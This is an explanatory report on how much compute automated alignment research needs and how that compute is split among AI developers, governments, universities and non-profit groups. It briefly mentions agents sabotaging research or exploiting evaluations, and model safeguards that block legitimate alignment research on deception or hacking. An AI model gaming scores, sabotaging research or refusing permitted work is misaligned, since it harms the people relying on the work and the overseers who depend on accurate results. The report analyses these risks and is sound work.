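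Chen and colleagues also tried a problem closer to what a frontier developer would face. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full training.

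### Why some projects need far more experiment compute

The studies of small models used little compute because their experiments were short. Training all 1,601 methods for half an hour each would have taken about 800 H200-hours. An alignment project that has to change or observe a frontier model may need thousands of times as much compute for a single experiment.

Some interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, takes relatively little compute. One method in Wen and colleagues' study included a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal numbers without changing the model. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Running 10 million tokens through a model with 4 billion parameters would therefore take about 80 million billion operations, which one H100 could do in about seven minutes at a fifth of its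 peak 16-bit speed.

Retraining a frontier model from scratch is at the other extreme. OpenAI's final training runs for the models it released cost about $500 million in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 250 million H100-hours. The 10,000 H100e in the example alignment budget would take almost three years to do that much training, with none left to run the agents.

Most alignment work on large models falls between these extremes, because it starts from a model that already exists. Even then, the compute and time each attempt takes affect what agents can try. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues kept both low by letting the agent change only the training data, not the training method. They also gave 12 agents a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

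Testing can become more expensive than training. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. A test that needed 100 runs of 48 hours at $4 an hour would cost $19,200, more than Wen and colleagues' entire study, and would take two days even with all the runs in parallel. If such experiments are common, alignment research could improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is often quicker.

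This makes *e* the factor that varies most between projects. Using the low-case estimate of the compute needed to run an agent, 10,000 H100e can support about 6,100 agents if each needs 1 H100e for experiments, 99 if each needs 100, and 10 if each needs 1,000.

### Whether more agents produce proportionally more research

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". This is plausible when a problem has many independent ideas to try and each test is quick, but much less so when each experiment depends on the last one. Twenty half-hour experiments that have to run in sequence take ten hours, however many agents are available.

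The agents seem to benefit from working together. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each condition was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Agents may also duplicate each other's work. In Wen and colleagues' study, nine agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, while nine assigned different directions explored more widely, improved faster and reached a higher score. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on human ideas, even when five agents each received a different one. Their runs also kept improving as the variety of ideas declined slightly. Variety may matter less when the literature already contains a method that works, as it did for many of the failures they studied. For sycophancy,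 98% of the proposed methods built on the same earlier technique.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents could get by with fewer experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tests it, and finding short tests that use little compute and predict the results of long ones. If this succeeds, extra agents could partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Success depends on small-scale results holding at larger scale, and the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but Wen and colleagues' production test showed no clear gain.

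Even before agents did much of the research, companies used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that experiments are a serious constraint. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the cost of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, measured at API prices, was roughly doubling each month. At that rate, running the agents could soon take a much larger share of research compute, although the doubling cannot continue for long.

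The broader dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could cause rapidly accelerating progress without more chips depends on the same question of how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise and that researchers should run experiments to settle it.

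Human review sets another limit. If people must do 10% of a project's work and nothing can speed that part up, even unlimited agents can make the project at most ten times faster. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

*Speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ n)*

Here *h* is the share of the work that people must do and *n* is how many times faster the agents do the rest. If *h* is 10%, agents that work 100 times faster make the whole project only about nine times faster.

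Reliable scores can reduce the amount of human review needed. At Chen and colleagues' rate of one method per 1.6 agent-hours, the 6,100 agents in the low case would produce about 90,000 methods a day. Spending an hour checking each one would take over 11,000 full-time reviewers, while checking only the highest-scoring method of every 150 would take about 76.

But selecting by score becomes riskier as the number of attempts grows. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high with 150 methods and about 4 with 15,000. Separate tests that the agents can't optimise for, like the unseen benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, help catch such lucky results.

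Bowkis and colleagues worry most about work without a reliable score, which lacks this safeguard. They argue that even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research, undetected errors could lead the developer to believe wrongly that its next model is safe. More agents would not fix this if they all made the same mistakes, and having more results that agree could even make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

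Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. If they are right, the benefit of extra compute will depend heavily on how much alignment work people can turn into tests with trustworthy scores.

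## Each sector's possible share of automated alignment research

At the end of 2025, frontier developers probably had more than ten times as much compute for AI research as governments, universities and non-profit groups combined. Their share of automated alignment research could be smaller or larger than that implies, depending on the fraction of research compute each sector uses for alignment. Among developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have public figures for this fraction, and nobody has measured it for the other sectors.

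### What developers allocate to safety

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it received far less than that through OpenAI's quarterly compute budget and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

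*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a later report in The New Yorker, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work, and has described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, not this team alone. Most of the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

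The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. Even the most generous reading would have become a small commitment, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100e at the end of that year. A fifth of that is 20,000 H100e, or just over 1% of what OpenAI had two years later. (The pledge would have been worth more if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

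More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The estimate covers only one week, so one large training run could change the percentage a good deal. "Safety" may also include work other than alignment.

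Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research by AI agents, while EconoTimes describes it as the agents' share of all research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that 6 to 12% went to "safety monitoring". If Business Today is right, the 12% would be very useful because it would measure automated safety research directly. Until that is clear, 6% is the safer number.

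If half of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e went to research at the end of 2025, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100e. This is four times as much as 1% of OpenAI's research compute.

A developer's safety share also depends on what it counts as safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much compute OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds. Monitoring can catch an agent that does something dangerous, but it isn't research into how to make the next agent safer. If the overhead applied to all research compute, a company that counted it as safety work could report a share of about 17% (20 ÷ 120) without doing any more alignment research.

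### What outside researchers can buy

A university or non-profit group can rent chips or buy output from a developer's models, so its budget limits its alignment research more than the number of chips it owns does.

One percent of OpenAI's roughly 900,000 H100e of research compute is 9,000 H100e. A grant fund's equivalent is:

*H100e rented for a year = annual budget ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)*

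A fund of $100 million a year would rent about 5,700 to 7,600 H100e at $1.50 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, a reasonable price range in 2025. Renting has become more expensive since then.

| Price per H100e-hour | Basis | H100e for $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50–2.00 | Typical of 2025 | 5,700–7,600 |
| $1.70–2.10 | Three-year contracts in August 2025, plus the 30% rise by May 2026 | 5,400–6,700 |
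| about $4.20 | British government's valuation, June 2026 | 2,700 |
| about $4.50 | Google's rental from SpaceX, from October 2026 | 2,500 |

The British figure comes from *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026), in which DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, values 160,000 GPU-hours on national research machines at over £500,000. That is just over £3 an hour, or around $4.20 at $1.33 to the pound, assuming each GPU counts as about one H100e. This is an official valuation, not a market price, but it is close to what Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

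A grant fund may not be able to get the lower prices, because a funder that approves budgets one year at a time cannot easily sign a three-year contract. At 2026 prices, $100 million would rent between 2,500 and 6,700 H100e. Matching 1% of OpenAI's research compute would cost $134 million to $355 million a year.

Buying model output gives a similar result. Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour for each of their agents, excluding experiments. At that rate, $100 million buys 25 million agent-hours, enough to keep about 2,850 agents working around the clock for a year. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour including model training, so the fund could support only about 520 of them. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, across all kinds of research and engineering.

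### Three scenarios

The number of agents that each H100e supports drops out of a comparison between sectors if everyone uses similar agents and similar experiments. The shares then depend on three factors, total compute (*C*), the fraction for research (*r*) and the fraction of research compute for alignment (*a*):

*Sector's share = its C × r × a ÷ the sum of C × r × a over all four sectors*

The scenarios use holdings at the end of 2025 and leave out other companies and all Chinese organisations.

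| Sector | Total compute (H100e) | Research compute (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4.3–8.8 million | 2.15–4.4 million | Five developers' estimates, half for research |
| Governments | 180,000–650,000 | 90,000–325,000 | Most of a 1–4% public share, half for AI research |
| Academia | 20,000–150,000 | 10,000–75,000 | The rest of that public share, half for AI research |
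| Non-profit groups | 300–3,000 | 300–3,000 | Guess from grant budgets |

The developers' range comes from published estimates, but the split between governments and academia is a guess, as is the assumption that half of their compute is available for AI research. For non-profit groups, a rough guide is the $40 million that the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered for technical safety research in early 2025. Researchers could rent 1,000 to 2,700 H100e for a year if they spent all of it on chips, but they also need to pay salaries.

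In the first scenario, every sector gives the same fraction of its research compute to alignment. In the second, developers give 1%, governments and universities give 20%, and non-profit safety groups give all of it. In the third, developers still give 1%, and a $100 million fund, split equally between universities and non-profit groups, pays for all outside work. Governments may finance the fund, but they run no agents themselves.

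| Sector | Equal fractions | 1% at developers, high outside | $100 million in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 84–98% | 21–68% | 76–95% |
| Governments | 2–13% | 23–73% | 0% |
| Academia | 0.2–3% | 2–27% | 3–12% |
| Non-profit groups | under 0.2% | 0.2–7% | 3–12% |

The low end of each range combines the least favourable values for that sector with the most favourable values for the others, and the high end does the reverse. Both extremes are therefore unlikely.

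Outsiders have a large share only in the second scenario, which would require a large change in policy. Nothing suggests that governments or universities give close to 20% of their AI research compute to alignment. That 20% would amount to 20,000 to 80,000 H100e, and renting even the lower amount would cost about $300 million a year. The 1% assumed for developers is also at the low end of the reported figures. If all five developers gave 6%, as Anthropic reports doing, their share would rise to 61–93% in the second scenario and 95–99% in the third.

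Changing one input at a time from middle values in the second scenario can show which input matters most. With 3.05 million H100e of research compute at developers, 200,000 in the public sector and 1,000 at non-profit groups, developers do 43% of the work.

| Input changed | Values tried | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' and universities' fraction for alignment | 20% down to 1% | 43–91% |
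| Developers' fraction for alignment | 1% up to 6% | 43–82% |
| Public-sector holdings | 0.8 million down to 0.2 million H100e | 27–59% |
| Developers' total compute | 4.3 million up to 8.8 million H100e | 34–52% |

The result depends most on the fraction of compute that goes to alignment, especially outside the developers. A survey of what public machines are used for would narrow the result much more than better chip counts would. Public holdings could matter more if the guess of 1 to 4% is wrong. With the firm bounds of 0.4% and 14% instead, the developers' share of automated alignment research could be anywhere from 9% to 78%, though a public share of compute near 14% is unlikely.

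The equal-efficiency assumption probably slightly overstates outsiders' share, because they pay a developer's profit margin when they buy model output, and university chips are often old. However, outsiders may get more results from each chip by choosing projects that need little compute, such as work on small models.

### Proposals to raise the developers' share

Several writers in 2026 proposed that developers move more compute into safety. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure is based on a loose analogy to nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs, and ptd presents it as an achievable first step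 rather than a sufficient amount. A plan from IFP, an American think tank, would reward companies for moving resources out of automated AI research once that research passes a defined level of risk. The resources would go to safety research, protection for society or wider use of existing AI.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, so more compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking chips from capability research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Taking them from customers does not delay those models but reduces service now. Which option harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the better models.

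In Gan's main calibration, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point, even under the best such rule he tested. Because the starting risks are assumed, the model is little help in estimating how dangerous AI is. But its results suggest that a developer could do much more safety research without slowing its other research.

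If developers adopted such proposals, the total amount of alignment research would grow, but outsiders' share would shrink. A quarter of the five developers' research compute is about 760,000 H100e, over a hundred times what $100 million could rent. A rule could keep outsiders' share from shrinking by requiring developers to lend some of the compute to outside researchers. One percent of the developers' research compute would be about 30,000 H100e, at least four times what the fund could rent.

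### What outside safety researchers get

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest public body in the field. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. That could rent roughly 2,200 to 5,900 H100e if the institute spent it all on chips, but it also has to pay staff and test new models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

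The institute also funds outside work through its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for around 60 projects. Amazon also provides cloud credits. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, or $600,000. A team that spent an average grant entirely on chips at $2.00 per H100e-hour could run 34 H100e for a year. This is far more than the four GPUs of a typical academic project, but under 0.5% of the 9,000 H100e in the comparison with OpenAI.

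Developers' own access programmes can be much smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits per application. At $4 an agent-hour, that pays for 250 hours, about as many as Chen and colleagues' agents used on a single alignment failure, not counting any model training.

Developers have offered far more for other kinds of safety. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity programme. That is over seven times the Alignment Project's total, although credits cost a developer less than their face value. The offer suggests that developers could fund much more outside alignment research.

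Anthropic's shares may provide a larger source of money. The company plans to put 5% of them into a public benefit fund, and with its founders' and employees' pledges, about 20% of the company would go to public purposes (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, the 5% stake is worth $5 billion, so spending 2% of it a year would provide $100 million. But in its announcement, Anthropic named the labour market as a focus and did not promise anything for alignment.

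Researchers who can afford API access still face other limits. Commercial terms usually forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model, and a developer's safeguards may block legitimate alignment research requests about deception or hacking. API customers also can't examine a closed model's internals or retrain it freely, and sometimes they can't use the strongest model at all. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected cybersecurity partners instead of releasing it to the public. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, avoid most of these restrictions, but the AI Security Institute found that recent ones were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

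Some outsiders negotiate closer access to developers. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and will check figures such as its safety share. If that happens, outsiders could for the first time verify how much compute a developer gives to safety.

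### Whether concentration inside developers is a problem

The main objection to leaving alignment research to developers is that they would be judging their own products. A company that finds a serious fault in its next model may have to delay a release worth billions of dollars, so it has a reason to ask easier questions or accept weak evidence. Internal priorities can also change quickly. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, which was led by a company co-founder, but the team still couldn't get the GPUs it asked for.

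A related worry is that companies may not publish their alignment results. Kahn reports that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. The agreements gave the people best placed to report a problem a strong reason to stay silent, but they don't show that OpenAI hid any alignment results.

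Developers also have few people to check what their agents produce. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate is rough, but if it is close, extra agents could soon produce more research than those people can review.

Some of the most useful work, however, requires a developer's cooperation. To repeat Chen and colleagues' work on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside group would have needed Anthropic either to share the model, raising the risk of theft, or to run every experiment on the group's behalf. Researchers inside a developer can also put a successful method into the next model without negotiating. If new models arrive every few months, a method that takes a year to reach the developer may no longer suit the models it is training.

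The argument for speed is strongest for finding new methods on frontier models and weaker for checking them, which takes much less compute. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, so repeating only the best one would take less than 1% of the original training compute. If developers spent 30,000 H100e on searches like this, outsiders could repeat every winning method with about 200 H100e. Even if thorough testing took ten times as much, a $100 million fund could pay for it.

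Outside checks would be less independent if the checkers used the same models as the developer. A university that used Claude to review Claude's research, for example, could miss errors that Claude missed while doing the research. Using another company's model or an open-weight one would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Outsiders would also need the developer to publish its methods, including those that failed, and to let them test the model it plans to release.
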